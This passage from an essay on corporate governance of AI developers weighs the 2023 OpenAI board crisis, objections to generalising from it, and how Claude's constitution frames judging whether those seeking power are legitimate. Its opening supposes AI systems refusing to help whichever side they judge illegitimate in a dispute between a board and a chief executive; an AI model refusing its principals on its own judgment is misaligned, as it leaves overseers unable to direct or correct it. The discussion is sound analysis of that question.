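AI systems might themselves refuse to help the wrong side in a similar dispute, but they would have to work out which side that was. Anthropic asks Claude to consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, remains accountable and acts openly. These criteria would have been hard to apply in November 2023. OpenAI's directors followed a lawful procedure, but they acted in secret and answered to nobody outside the board. Altman built a voluntary alliance, which Anthropic counts as a fair method, and did it partly in public, but he used it to overturn a decision the board had the right to make.

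The LessWrong post *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better* says it is extremely unclear what Claude should do when the people directing it are illegitimate. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thezvi argues that it is too early to make the constitution hard to amend, because Anthropic will need to correct it. That is sensible, but it makes control over amendments one of the things a board and a chief executive might fight over. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, says the real power lies with the corporation that builds and configures the model, which leaves open who inside the corporation holds it.

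### Objections to generalising

OpenAI's board had legal power and still lost, so legal power is not always enough. But one case cannot show that such boards usually lose, and no other AI developer's board has dismissed a leader against the wishes of both staff and investors. The lesson is best treated as a warning about a particular combination of circumstances, and how often that combination occurs is unknown.

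OpenAI's structure was also unusual, since very few companies worth $80 billion answer to a charity whose directors choose their own successors. The directors had no shareholders to support them, but also none who could vote them out. A board that investors could replace would have lost to the same coalition sooner. Anyone who thinks OpenAI was too unusual to learn from should be more worried about the government projects, which would also have overseers with no financial stake and would be even less like existing companies.

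The objection that the directors simply handled the dismissal badly is harder to answer. The crisis may show only that unprepared overseers lose. A better-prepared board would have had a better chance, but nobody can say whether that chance would have been good. Market Basket's second board had the owners' support as well as a plan, so its case doesn't show how much preparation alone would have helped.

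Finally, employees' power to reverse a board's decision is harmless, and perhaps valuable, if they use it only against bad decisions. In that case, companies don't need to remove it. OpenAI's staff may have been right, but most of those who signed the letter did not know why the directors had dismissed Altman, so they could not judge whether the dismissal was justified. They could judge how the directors had handled it, and their criticism of that was largely fair. A staff that reacts mainly to how a board behaves will sometimes protect a company from incompetent directors, but it may also keep a leader in place who should have been removed.
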